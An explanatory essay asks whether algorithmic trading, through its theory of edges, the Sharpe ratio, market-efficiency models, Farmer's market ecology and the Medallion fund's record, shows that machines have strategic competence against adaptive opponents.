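# Algorithmic trading and adaptive markets as evidence on machine strategic competence

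## How machines trade and how a trading edge is measured

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides some or all of what to trade, when, and how much. Programs have traded shares, futures and currencies for decades, against people and other programs, so financial markets are one of the few places with a long record of machines competing for real money against opponents who adapt to them. Some writers on AI now treat this record as evidence about what machines can do.

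The more familiar evidence comes from board games. The best chess engines have ratings above 3600 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2882, according to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. That gap would suggest the person scores one or two points in a hundred games, though the comparison is rough because engines mostly earn their ratings against other engines. But the rules of chess and Go never change, and a program can also go back to an earlier position, try a different move and see what follows. *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, gives this ability to go back as one reason for the success of the game-playing program AlphaZero. A trader can't take back an order, and the market changes as other traders change their methods,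 go broke or arrive. A pattern that made money last year can stop working without warning.

To judge what machines achieve in markets, where opponents change and the rules of success shift with them, we need to know who is trading and what counts as doing well, because winning margins are tiny and luck can hide them for years.

### Who trades

A quantitative fund, or quant fund, relies mainly on statistical models to choose its investments. A discretionary manager may use the same data and similar software, but a person makes the decisions. An index fund holds the shares in a market in proportion to each company's total market value, without trying to pick winners, so it earns the market's return less a small fee.

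A market maker, by contrast, quotes two prices at once, say $99.98 to buy and $100.02 to sell, and earns the four cents between them (the bid-ask spread) when one customer sells to it and another buys from it. It risks losing money to a better-informed customer who buys at $100.02 just before the price rises to $101. People on exchange floors and at telephones used to do this work. The law professors Rauterberg and Mahoney describe how, in US shares, automated order matching has mostly replaced them, and firms that trade their own money by algorithm have overtaken the old specialists and dealers.

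Many of those firms are high-frequency traders, which send and cancel orders within fractions of a second. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* explains that they seek a small profit on each trade. Some make markets. Others practise arbitrage, such as buying a share on one exchange and selling it on another where the price is slightly higher. Others try to guess which large orders are coming and trade ahead of them.

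It matters which of these businesses a claim about "machines" refers to. In *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026*, Davies (2026) described a miserable year for quant funds. Yet by November 2026 the market maker Citadel Securities had already equalled its record revenue of 2025, and Hudson River Trading, another electronic trading firm, had raised its revenue by 74% over nine months. Davies's explanation is that prices kept swinging without moving far overall, which suits a firm that stands between buyers and sellers who keep changing their minds. Citadel Securities sells a service that was in high demand, so its revenue doesn't show that its programs are cleverer than those of the quant funds.

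The categories also overlap. Jane Street, which has long presented itself mainly as a market maker, lost about $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month in ten years. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026) reported in *Jane Street七月巨亏150亿 暴露对冲基金风险* that the loss exposed large bets on the direction of prices, of the kind a hedge fund makes. The firm was still on course for a record year.

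### From a signal to an order

A quant fund starts with a signal, a number it can compute today and hopes is related to tomorrow's returns. A simple one is how far a share has fallen in the past week compared with others in its industry, on the theory that hurried sellers push prices too low. Other signals take a lot of computing power to find. McMurray reports in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* that trading firms now train their own language models and use such models to find signals in messy data like satellite images.

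The program then turns the signal into a forecast. How far to trust the signal depends on its information coefficient, the correlation between a model's forecasts and the returns that follow. A coefficient of 1 would mean perfect foresight, and 0 is no better than guessing. Investment researcher Richard Grinold's standard rule multiplies the coefficient by the share's usual volatility and by the strength of the signal in standard deviations. If the coefficient is 0.015, the share typically moves 4% in a week, and the signal is two standard deviations above its average, the forecast is 0.015 × 4% × 2, or 0.12% for the week. That is about a thirtieth of the share's ordinary movement, and trading costs could easily use up most of it.

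Next the program weighs the forecasts against risk. It buys the shares with high forecasts, bets against those with low ones (by selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back cheaper), and trims positions that would lose money together, for instance if the oil price fell. Another program compares the fund's target positions with its current ones and sends orders for the difference. It usually splits a large order into many small ones, since the fund's own buying pushes the price up. The fund's return depends on every step in this process, so a language model that reads company news well has shown competence at only one part of what the return measures.

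Before it risks money, a fund normally runs a backtest, which calculates what the strategy would have earned on past data. This is the closest a trader can get to the chess program's second try, but it's a poor substitute because past prices don't react to imaginary orders. Backtests also make it easy to fool oneself. Someone who tests a thousand worthless and unrelated rules on the same history should expect about 23 of them to look good by a common statistical standard (a t-statistic above 2, explained below). *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a theoretical paper on how much a trader with limited computing power can learn from a market, derives a ceiling on the information coefficient that such a trader can sustain. Any part of a backtest result above that ceiling is fitted noise, with an expected value of zero on new data.

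### Why beating the market is zero-sum

Shares as a whole make money because companies make profits. If the market returns 8% in a year, everyone who holds it can earn 8% without anyone losing. But some investors can beat the 8% only if others fall short of it, as the economist William Sharpe showed in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991). Sharpe calls investors passive if they hold every security in the market's own proportions, and active otherwise. Passive investors earn the market's return before costs. The market's return is the weighted average of what passive and active investors earn, so the average active dollar must also earn 8% before costs. If half the active money makes 10%, the other half makes 6%. Research and trading cost money, so after costs the average active dollar earns less than the market.

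Pedersen objects in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* that the arithmetic is correct for a fixed set of securities over a single period, but that in the real world companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and indexes change their members. An index fund has to trade when this happens, and an active trader may profit at its expense. Active traders can therefore win from index funds as well as from other investors, but each gain still comes from whoever is on the other side of the trade.

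Sharpe's paper includes a caveat that seems more important for judging machines: one group of active investors can beat the market on average if another group does worse. Sharpe's example was professionals winning from individuals. By the same logic, every machine could beat the market if people lost to it. But as machines take over more of the trading, they have to win more from each other, and their average advantage over the market shrinks towards zero even if each program improves every year. Similarly, chess engines that play only other engines score 50% on average. Low average profits among machine traders are therefore not enough to show that machines trade badly.

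### Alpha, leverage and the Sharpe ratio

Alpha, or edge, is the expected return beyond what the risks taken would earn anyway. Suppose cash earns 2% and the market 10%. A fund with $100 borrows another $50 at 2% and puts all $150 into an index fund. It gains $15, pays $1 in interest, and reports a return of 14%. It has beaten the market by four points but has no alpha, because anyone could have borrowed and done the same. Borrowing to hold positions larger than one's own capital is called leverage, and it enlarges losses too. If the market had fallen by 20%, the fund would have lost 31%.

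The Sharpe ratio, also invented by William Sharpe, measures return relative to risk in a way that leverage doesn't change. *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio* (O'Connor) defines it as the average return in excess of the return on cash, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Using borrowed money to make a position 50% larger multiplies both numbers by 1.5 and leaves the ratio unchanged. People usually quote the ratio per year. The average return grows in proportion to time, but the volatility of independent returns grows only with the square root of time, so one annualizes a daily ratio by multiplying it by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year (Gundersen, 2022, *The Sharpe Ratio*). A daily ratio of 0.1 becomes a yearly ratio of about 1.6.

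A fund can use leverage to earn a large return from a strategy with a small one. A strategy that earns 3% above cash with a volatility of 2% has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5, and at five times leverage it earns 15% above cash with a volatility of 10%. At that leverage, a 20% loss on the positions wipes out the fund. The Sharpe ratio also treats volatility as the only risk. A strategy that makes a little money almost every month but takes a huge loss once in fifteen years can have a high Sharpe ratio until that loss occurs.

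### A bettor who is right 50.75% of the time

Take a bettor who stakes one dollar at even odds and wins 50.75% of the time. The average gain per bet is 0.5075 − 0.4925 = 0.015 dollars, and the standard deviation is almost exactly one dollar. One bet is close to a coin toss. Over N independent bets in a year, the expected profit is 0.015 × N and the standard deviation is √N, so the yearly Sharpe ratio is

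Sharpe ratio = 0.015 × √N

With 10,000 bets a year, the bettor expects to make $150, give or take $100. The ratio is 1.5, and about one year in fifteen will show a loss. With a million bets a year, the expected profit is $15,000, give or take $1,000, so the ratio is 15 and the bettor would almost never have a losing year.

The bettor's information coefficient is also 0.015, and the formula is a case of what investment researchers call the fundamental law of active management. *Quant 4.0* (2023) gives it as IR = IC × √breadth, where IC is the information coefficient and breadth is the number of independent investment decisions in a year. IR is the information ratio, which is similar to the Sharpe ratio but uses a benchmark such as a share index instead of cash. A machine can get by with a coefficient as small as 0.015 because it can bet so often. By the conversion in *Financial Epiplexity*,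 that coefficient corresponds to about 0.00016 bits of information per bet, so the bettor would need some 6,000 bets to accumulate one bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

The weak word in the law is "independent". A portfolio of ten shares is not ten independent bets, as *How many independent bets are there?* points out, since shares rise and fall together. If the results of any two bets have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

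Sharpe ratio = 0.015 × √(N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

If ρ is 0.0001, which is far too small to notice in a pair of shares, the ratio for 10,000 bets drops from 1.5 to about 1.1. For a million bets it drops from 15 to just under 1.5, so making a hundred times as many bets raises the ratio by only about 0.4. No number of further bets will lift it above 1.5.

Skill doesn't stay fixed either. *Quant 4.0* notes that a fund that acts on weaker signals to make more bets will usually be right less often. The coefficient also drifts over time. *Turnover-Adjusted Information Ratio* (2021) describes Qian and Hua's version of the law, which divides the average coefficient by its volatility. If a model's monthly coefficient averages 0.015 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the yearly information ratio is about 1.7, however many shares the model covers. So a yearly figure of 15 is best read as the result the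 formula would give if every bet were separate and the edge never changed.

### How long a record has to be

An outsider sees only the record and has to judge whether luck could have produced it. The usual tool is the t-statistic, the average result divided by the uncertainty in that average. The uncertainty in an average yearly return is the yearly volatility divided by the square root of the number of years, and so

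t-statistic ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

By convention, researchers start to take a result seriously at a t-statistic of about 2, which a trader with no skill reaches by luck roughly once in 44 tries. A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years to get there, one with a ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen, and the imaginary bettor with a ratio of 15 needs about a week. These figures are averages, so half of all funds with a true ratio of 1 would still be below 2 after four years. Among a thousand funds with no skill, about 23 would be above 2, and those are the most likely to advertise their results. The calculation also assumes that the edge lasts as long as the record, which is a strong assumption when competitors are learning.

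### Markets as a test of strategy

Strategic competence is the ability to reach goals against opponents who anticipate and respond. A trading program can have a good deal of it without having anything close to a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a superiority large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on the actor's situation, since a technology that could have let an actor dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

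People who test AI systems like markets because future prices can't leak into training data and results are easy to score. The company Nof1 argues in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that fixed sets of questions end up in training data and models memorise the answers, so it wants to test models in real, competitive markets instead. *AI-Trader* (2025), a test on live prices, makes the same point. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) grades simulated trading on returns, Sharpe ratio and largest loss, so no second model has to judge the first. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) describes a general move in financial testing from static tasks to simulations and then to live markets.

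Traders also face strong opposition, because a share price combines what a great many other traders know. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, therefore describes the stock market as a real example of something smarter than any one person across a broad domain. Very few people can predict tomorrow's price better than a well-traded market can.

The arithmetic above also shows that short tests are unreliable, however. After two months, a trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has an expected t-statistic of about 0.4, so a ranking of such traders mostly reflects luck. Barak and Edelman class choosing shares to maximise next week's return as a short-term goal, like winning a game of chess. Their long-term goals include setting a company's strategy for the next decade and taking over the world, and they expect a machine's advantage to shrink as the horizon grows.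 A fund that wins a million small bets a year has shown that it can win small bets against people who want to stop it, but a Sharpe ratio can't show whether that skill carries over to a ten-year plan.

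## Why theory says an edge should be small and temporary

Suppose a program discovers that a certain share usually rises by 1% on Fridays. Its owner buys on Thursday, which pushes up Thursday's price and leaves less of a rise for Friday. If this makes money, the owner buys more the next week, and other traders who spot the pattern join in, until the Friday rise no longer covers the cost of trading. Economists have built several theories on this mechanism. The theories differ on how much of the profit it removes and how quickly, and therefore on how surprising a long run of trading profits should be.

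### The efficient-market hypothesis

The efficient-market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in a 1970 review, holds that prices fully reflect all available information. The weak form covers only past prices. If that is true, no program could profit from patterns in a price chart. The semi-strong form adds all public information, such as company accounts and news, and the strong form adds private information too. A fund that trades on price history is betting that the weak form is wrong, and anyone who uses a language model to trade on news reports is betting that the semi-strong form is wrong.

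If prices already reflect everything people know, only news can move them. Nobody can predict news, so price movements look random. Paul Samuelson proved a version of this in 1965, assuming that all traders forecast the average price perfectly. Investors in an efficient market can still earn more than they would from cash by accepting the risk of holding shares, but they can't expect any alpha on top of that.

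This makes the hypothesis awkward to test, because measuring alpha requires a model of what the risks should have earned. Suppose a program buys shares of small companies and makes 12% a year for twenty years, while a standard risk model predicts 9%. The market may have underpriced the shares. Or small companies may tend to fail together in a bad recession, and investors may want three extra points a year for bearing that risk, which the model left out. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem, because every test of market efficiency also tests a model of risk. With another twenty years of data, we would be surer that the extra three points are real, but no surer what causes them.

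*Return Decomposition of Hybrid Strategies in the Brazilian Market* (2026), a recent example, reports significant alpha from strategies that use public information. It treats this as evidence against the semi-strong form of the efficient market hypothesis in Brazil, but adds that one portfolio can't refute the hypothesis in general. A defender of efficiency could answer that the alpha is compensation for a risk the study left out.

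That answer is more plausible for some traders than others. It's hard to think of a risk that would justify the imaginary bettor's yearly Sharpe ratio of 15. But a fund that holds positions for months, with a ratio of 0.5, could easily be earning a premium for bearing the risk of a crisis that hasn't happened yet.

### Why someone has to be paid for analysis

The efficient-market hypothesis also has a logical problem. Analysis costs money, and if prices already reflect everything an analyst could find out, it earns nothing, so nobody should bother. But then it's unclear how the information got into prices. Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) turned this puzzle into a model with an exact solution.

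Traders in the model choose between a safe asset and a risky share that will pay u = θ + ε. Nobody can learn ε in advance, but any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, such as the price of a research report. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high, which pushes up the price. The others know this, so they treat the price as a clue to θ.

Uninformed traders can't tell exactly what informed traders know from the price, because the supply of shares also varies at random and they don't observe that variation. A high price may mean that the informed traders have good news, or only that few people happen to be selling this week. In a real market, the random part would include people who sell shares to buy a house.

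All traders in the model are equally averse to risk, and the number a measures how averse they are. If a is one per million dollars, a trader would pay about $5,000 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $100,000. With an interest rate of zero, an informed trader buys (θ − price) / (a × variance of ε) shares, so the order grows with the gap between θ and the price and shrinks as risk or risk aversion rises.

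Traders are free to choose whether to pay. If those who pay do better, others start paying; if they do worse, some stop. The market settles where the two groups do equally well, which happens when

(variance of u left after seeing the price) / (variance of u left after learning θ) = exp(2ac)

For a research report that costs $50,000 and the trader with an a of one per million, ac is 0.05 and the ratio is exp(0.1), or about 1.105. If the traders who bought the report still face a standard deviation of $10 a share, those who only watched the price face about $10.51. That difference is worth exactly $50,000 to each buyer of the report, so after paying for it they are no better off than anyone else. Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", meaning that prices have to stay slightly wrong for traders to recover the cost of the research that corrects them.

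Without the random supply, every movement in the price comes from informed traders, so everyone else can work out θ from it. Each buyer of the report notices that they could save $50,000 and do just as well, so they all stop buying. The price then contains no information, and the first trader to buy the report would have a large advantage. The market therefore has no equilibrium, provided the report is worth its cost when nobody else has it. Fama had observed that prices will fully reflect information if it's free. Grossman and Stiglitz show that prices can do so only if it's free, and they describe their aim as redefining market efficiency, not destroying it.

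In the model, more random buying and selling leaves the accuracy of prices unchanged. It makes prices less accurate at first, but this raises the reward for analysis, so more traders pay for it, and the two effects cancel exactly. A crowd of careless amateurs would therefore draw more machines into the market without leaving each machine a larger edge.

### What cheaper and better analysis does

Computers have made analysis cheaper, and the model's formulas show the expected effect. The table assumes that θ accounts for half the payoff's variance and that a typical fluctuation in supply leaves each trader with $100,000 of risk from ε. The information coefficient, measured after allowing for what the price already reveals, is √(1 − exp(−2ac)).

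| Cost of the analysis | Variance ratio | Share of the variation in θ that the price reveals | Information coefficient of those who pay | Traders who pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1.105 | 89% | 0.31 | 29% |
| $25,000 | 1.051 | 95% | 0.22 | 43% |
| $10,000 | 1.020 | 98% | 0.14 | 70% |
| $5,000 | 1.010 | 99% | 0.10 | 99% |

When the cost of analysis falls from $50,000 to $5,000, the informed traders' coefficient drops by about two-thirds, although their analysis is just as good. Average spending on analysis across all traders also falls, from about $14,600 to about $5,000, even though more than three times as many of them now pay for it. A trader who can get the analysis for $5,000 while everyone else still pays $50,000 is $45,000 better off, but only until the others can get it at that price too.

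These coefficients are far above the bettor's 0.015. The model gives 0.015 only if the cost falls to about $110 per bet. A cost that low may be realistic for a quant fund, which spreads one research budget over a huge number of small bets.

Better analysis works differently from cheaper analysis. Suppose a new program can forecast 99% of the variance of the payoff instead of half of it, and still costs $50,000. By the same formulas, only about 4% of traders would buy it. These buyers face so little remaining risk that they trade heavily on the slightest mispricing, and their trades reveal 99.9% of the variation in θ to everyone else for free. The program is still worth only $50,000 to each buyer. In this model, a modest trading profit is therefore very weak evidence of how good the forecaster is.

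The theory relies heavily on the assumptions that every trader is too small to move the price alone and that anyone can buy the same information at the same cost. It therefore doesn't cover a firm with a forecasting model that nobody else can get.

### Why anyone takes the other side

Trading itself is also hard to explain if everyone is rational. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) ask whether a grain trader can profit from a private report on the crop received halfway through the growing season. Their answer, the no-trade theorem, is that under certain conditions private information gives nobody a reason to trade. Earlier trading must already have given people the holdings that suit them, and people must dislike risk and agree on how to interpret evidence. It must also be common knowledge that everybody accepts the trade, meaning that each of them knows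 it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Their example has two people, here called Ann and Ben, and five possible states of the world. The table gives the probability of each state together with a rise or fall in the price.

| State | Price rises | Price falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ann and Ben are considering a bet in which he pays her a dollar if the price rises and she pays him a dollar if it falls. There are five possible states. Ann knows only whether the true state is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and Ben knows only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose the state is 3. Ann knows it is 3 or 4, and in those states the price rises two times out of three. Ben knows it is 2 or 3, and in those states the price falls two times out of three. Each expects to win, so both want to bet.

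But Ann can think about when Ben would agree. In state 1 he knows the price will probably rise, so he refuses. If Ann sees "1 or 2" and Ben says yes, the state must therefore be 2, where she loses three times out of four. So she should refuse when she sees "1 or 2", and she obviously refuses in state 5. Ben can follow this reasoning. If he sees "4 or 5" and Ann says yes, the state must be 4, which is bad for him, so he refuses too. The only remaining case is that Ann sees "3 or 4". Ben would then agree only in state 3, so if he says yes, she knows the bet is a fair coin toss. If she dislikes risk even slightly, she declines.

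Someone's willingness to trade with you is evidence that you shouldn't trade with them. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would accept him.

People nevertheless trade on an enormous scale. Around 2000, daily currency trading was already worth more than a trillion dollars, many times the world's daily output. So some of the theorem's conditions must fail in practice. Many people trade for reasons other than information: a pension fund sells shares to pay pensions, and an airline buys oil futures to protect itself against rising fuel prices. Others trade because they think they know more than they do. Economists often model such people as "noise traders". *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) introduces them as agents whose existence theorists have hypothesised. The random supply in the Grossman–Stiglitz model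 serves the same purpose.

A trading program's profits have to come from people who need to trade or people who are wrong, and if it trades only with equally clever programs, there may be neither. Being known as the best-informed trader is also a handicap, because others will refuse to trade with it. This is one reason to spread orders over several brokers and hide who is behind them.

Milgrom and Stokey point out that their theorem doesn't explain how informed traders' information gets into prices if those traders don't trade. They say that only a model of how prices form could answer this, and that their theorem applies to all such models in which traders have rational expectations. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that assuming rational expectations makes a theory of price formation unnecessary, because it supposes that every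 trader can already calculate the equilibrium price, which is the hard part of a trader's job. This seems to me a valid limit on the theorem, though anyone who is offered a bet still faces Ann and Ben's problem.

### Adaptive markets

All these theories describe a market that has finished adjusting. *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (Lo, 2004) describes one that is still adjusting. Lo wanted to reconcile the efficient-market hypothesis with evidence from behavioural economics that fear and greed drive investors. Borrowing from evolution, he proposes that traders compete for limited profits using rules of thumb that worked in the past, and that when conditions change, they change their methods or go broke. How efficient a market is depends on how many groups of traders compete in it and how much profit is available. The market for ten-year US Treasury notes is very efficient because so many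 people watch it, while the market for Italian Renaissance paintings is less so.

Unlike the older view, Lo's predicts that the reward for a given risk will change as the mix of traders changes. It also predicts that a strategy can fade and then recover. Merger arbitrage, which bets on whether announced takeovers will go through, did badly when mergers became rare after 2001 and recovered when they returned. On this view, a trader who wants to survive needs to find new methods more than to perfect the current one.

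Researchers usually test this by measuring how well past returns predict the next one, and allowing that predictability to change over time. *A Test of the Adaptive Market Hypothesis using a Time-Varying AR Model* (Noda, 2012) did so for two Japanese share indexes, the TOPIX and the TSE2. Efficiency varied in both but evolved only in the TOPIX, and Noda concluded that the results support Lo's hypothesis for that market. The Brazilian study found that alpha was concentrated in earlier years, when the market was less developed, and also interpreted this as a sign of adaptation.

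It's hard to see what result would have counted against the adaptive markets hypothesis, since it can explain a rise in efficiency by saying that traders learned and a fall by saying that conditions changed. *Evolving efficiency of the BRICS markets* (2024), which covers large emerging economies, describes a literature that assumes efficiency fluctuates. Advisor Perspectives' *What We Can Learn from Andrew Lo's Adaptive Markets* (2017) distinguishes insights that improve our judgement from true hypotheses and theories. Karl Popper held that a scientific hypothesis must be open to refutation, and by that standard Lo's idea looks more like an insight. It would become testable if someone named the relevant change in advance, such as a doubling in the number of competitors, and predicted how much an edge would shrink.

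### Trading strategies as species

Farmer, a trader, gave a more exact version of the evolutionary idea in *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, which he first circulated in the 1990s. He drew on his work at Prediction Company, a firm whose computers made all trading decisions. He treats a strategy as a species and the money invested in it as its population, which grows when the strategy is profitable and shrinks when it loses money.

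In Farmer's model, the profit one strategy makes from another rises with the correlation between its position now and the other's position in the next period, and falls with the correlation between the positions they hold at the same moment. A strategy therefore gains by buying before others do and loses by buying alongside them. This means that two traders with the same strategy always reduce each other's profits. Farmer shows that this is true even of trend followers, who buy whatever has been rising and are often thought to help each other by keeping the trend going.

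The model also covers the case that Grossman and Stiglitz leave out, a single trader large enough to move the price. If only one trader knows that the share rises by 1% on Fridays, that trader makes the most money by buying until half the rise is gone. Buying more would worsen the price enough to reduce the total profit. With N traders who each maximise their own profit, 1/(N + 1) of the original rise survives. (The paper prints 1/N, but its own formulas give 1/(N + 1).) Nine traders would leave a rise of 0.1%, and together they'd earn only 36% of what the single trader earned alone. A trader who keeps a pattern secret can therefore keep profiting from it, as long as the trader knows at what point to stop buying. Farmer warns that even the best traders find that point hard to estimate.

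He expects the process to take years or decades, because investors usually want a five-year record before they put much money into a strategy, and capital grows slowly. At 25% a year, a fund needs about thirty years to turn a million dollars into a billion. If outside investors help it double every year, it needs ten years.

Farmer also imagines a "super-agent" who knows every other trader's strategy and capital, and can simulate the entire market. Alone, this agent would make money. But a second super-agent, unknown to the first, could simulate the first as well and profit from its trades. Farmer conjectures that if every trader were a super-agent with perfect knowledge of the others, the market would reach the textbook equilibrium, where no opportunities for profit remain. He thinks real traders guard their secrets too well to get there, but that their attempts to guess each other's strategies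 may force them all to become more complex to keep up.

### A simulated market with three strategies

Farmer later returned to these ideas in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020), which simulates a market with one share, one bond that pays 1% a year, and three kinds of trader. Value investors estimate what the share is worth from its dividends and buy when the price is below that estimate. Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Noise traders pay some attention to value, but their estimate of it drifts at random for years at a time. Each day the simulation finds the price at which supply meets demand, and each group's wealth grows or shrinks with its returns.

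The returns depended strongly on how much money each group held, which ecologists call density dependence. In most of the range that the researchers consider realistic, whichever group was unusually small made the highest returns. When the noise traders' share of the wealth was held at 42%, both value investors and trend followers earned less as their own group grew. At one split of the wealth, with about 43% held by noise traders, 34% by value investors and 23% by trend followers, all three groups earned the same 2.05% a year, hardly more than the 2% from holding the stock.

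Near that point, each group's returns fell as the group grew, an effect called crowding that hurt real quant funds in August 2007. Trend followers' returns were about twenty times as sensitive to the size of their own group as noise traders' returns were. Each group also gained when either of the others grew, because any move away from the balance created mistakes for the rest to exploit. When value investors held most of the money, however, trend followers profited at their expense. When trend followers held 80% of the money, value investors exploited noise traders, trend followers exploited value investors, and noise traders exploited trend followers. Which of these strategies is best therefore depends on who else is in the market.

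On average, wealth in the simulation drifted towards the balanced point, but in individual runs it barely did. After 200 simulated years, the groups' shares of wealth were often more than 20% away from that point, and the market still had bursts of large price swings. The worst swings came when value investors had just lost a lot of money and trend followers were rich.

Skill is hard to distinguish from luck. Scholl and colleagues calculate that if a strategy's Sharpe ratio is 0.1 higher than the market's, it takes about 400 years to show this at the usual standard of statistical significance. Halving the advantage makes the wait four times as long. When they varied how quickly money followed past profits, from a tenth of the normal rate to three times the normal rate, the market approached its long-run state at about the same speed. Changing the amount of noise made a real difference. A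 faster computer can't shorten the wait for a strategy that makes a few bets a year, but a trader who makes a million nearly independent bets can find out much sooner. Competition should therefore remove an edge quickly if it comes from frequent bets, and slowly if it comes from infrequent ones.

The simulation has only three strategies, and none of them learns. Real traders would notice the gaps and invent new strategies to fill them, which might make the market less or more volatile. Scholl and colleagues leave that question open.

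### What can make an edge last

In these theories, an edge lasts only while something stops other traders from removing it, but there is no fixed date by which it must vanish. Cost can be the barrier. If a forecast requires a billion-dollar computing cluster, rivals won't copy it until they can afford one. In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, the gross profit can last forever because it covers only the cost of the forecast. A firm makes a net profit only while its costs are lower than its rivals'.

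Secrecy protects an edge until someone else finds the pattern, and studies of published strategies have measured how much returns fall after publication. Speed works because the first trader to act can profit from news before the price reflects it. But a trader loses that edge once somebody else is faster, and the cost of staying ahead reduces the profit.

The remaining possibility is that a firm finds new patterns as fast as competitors make the old ones unprofitable. From outside, this can look like a single lasting edge, even if every program the firm has run stopped working within a few years. A long record of this kind is good evidence that the whole research operation, including its people, data and budget, is competent, but not that any one machine is.

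## The track record of quantitative funds

Renaissance Technologies, founded in 1982 by the mathematician and former codebreaker Jim Simons, is the firm most likely to have kept finding new patterns faster than its competitors made the old ones unprofitable. Its Medallion fund is the best evidence that machines can beat a market for decades. Most other quant funds, including several at the same firm, have done far worse.

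### Medallion

Between 1988 and 2018, the Medallion fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees and never had a losing year. Bradford Cornell's paper *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* analyses these returns as a possible counterexample to the efficient-market hypothesis. Cornell, a finance professor, told Institutional Investor that he had read thousands of papers on investment performance and had "never seen anything like it" (*Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*).

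Medallion's fees are also unusual. According to Renaissance Technologies' *Form ADV* (2020), a brochure the firm files with the US regulator, the fund charges up to 5% of an investor's capital each year and up to 44% of the profits. In a year when the fund makes 66% before fees, an investor paying the maximum fees earns about 34% after them.

Outsiders can't check Medallion's returns. They come from a 2019 book on Simons by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, and the public figures for 2016 disagree. Cornell's table lists 35.6% after fees, while Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) lists 25%. But even if the true returns were ten points lower every year, the record would still be extraordinary.

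A million dollars that grew by 66% a year for 31 years would become more than $6 trillion, so most of the profit must have left the fund. Renaissance caps Medallion's size and pays out the gains because bigger orders would push prices against it. The fund is closed to outsiders, and its investors are mostly current and former staff, along with charities and a pension plan connected to the firm. Some pay no fees. The brochure also mentions two institutional accounts that follow the Medallion strategy.

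Little is known about how the fund makes its money. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, describes Simons's intense privacy as the biographer's main problem in its review of Zuckerman's book. The brochure adds only that Medallion trades several kinds of asset over short periods, and that the firm's researchers use statistics to find indicators that drive automated trading systems. This would fit the imaginary bettor who is right 50.75% of the time and bets very often, but the brochure doesn't say how many trades the fund makes or how often they win.

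### Whether luck could explain it

Medallion's unbroken run is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because with thousands of funds trying, some will have long winning streaks by chance. US shares rise in roughly three years out of four, so a fund with no skill that just held shares would have a chance of 0.75³¹, or about one in 7,500, of going 31 years without a loss. Among ten thousand such funds, we'd expect one or two to do so.

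The size of the returns is much harder to explain by luck. Cash earned about 3% a year over the period, so Medallion beat it by about 63 percentage points a year. Suppose the yearly returns had a standard deviation of 40 points, which favors the luck explanation because larger swings make a high average more likely by chance. The t-statistic is then 63/40 × √31, or about 8.8. A fund with no edge would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching this. If ten thousand such funds had each run for 31 years, the chance that even one of them reached it would still be below one in a hundred thousand.

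Medallion did best in bad times, which is evidence against a more serious alternative, that it earns a premium for some hidden risk. Such a fund should lose heavily when the risk materialises. Medallion gained 98.5% in 2000, when technology shares crashed, 82.4% in 2008, during the financial crisis, and 76% in the pandemic year of 2020, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance's Medallion Fund Surged 76% in 2020*. The firm could in principle have invented the numbers, but it has little reason to impress outsiders, since most of the investors are current or former employees.

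### The same firm's other funds

Renaissance also runs funds for outside clients. The largest is the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF), which holds more shares than it bets against and so usually gains when the market rises. The Institutional Diversified Alpha fund (RIDA) also trades futures, and the Institutional Diversified Global Equities fund (RIDGE) trades shares around the world. The table's figures come from Morningstar for 2016, BNN Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm's Rotten Run of Results* for 2020, Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge* for 2024 and Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* for 2026.

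| Fund | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 | January–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medallion | 25% | 76% | not public | not public |
| RIEF | 21.5% | −19% | 22.7% | 12.3% |
| RIDA | 10.7% | −32% | 15.6% | 22.4% |
| RIDGE | – | −31% | – | – |

Bloomberg's *Simons Makes Billions While Renaissance Investors Fume at Losses* reported that Simons gained $2.6 billion in 2020 while his clients lost billions. By April, the gap between Medallion and the other funds had reached 17 to 19 percentage points, which Cornell called "really surprising" in an interview for Whyte's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (2020).

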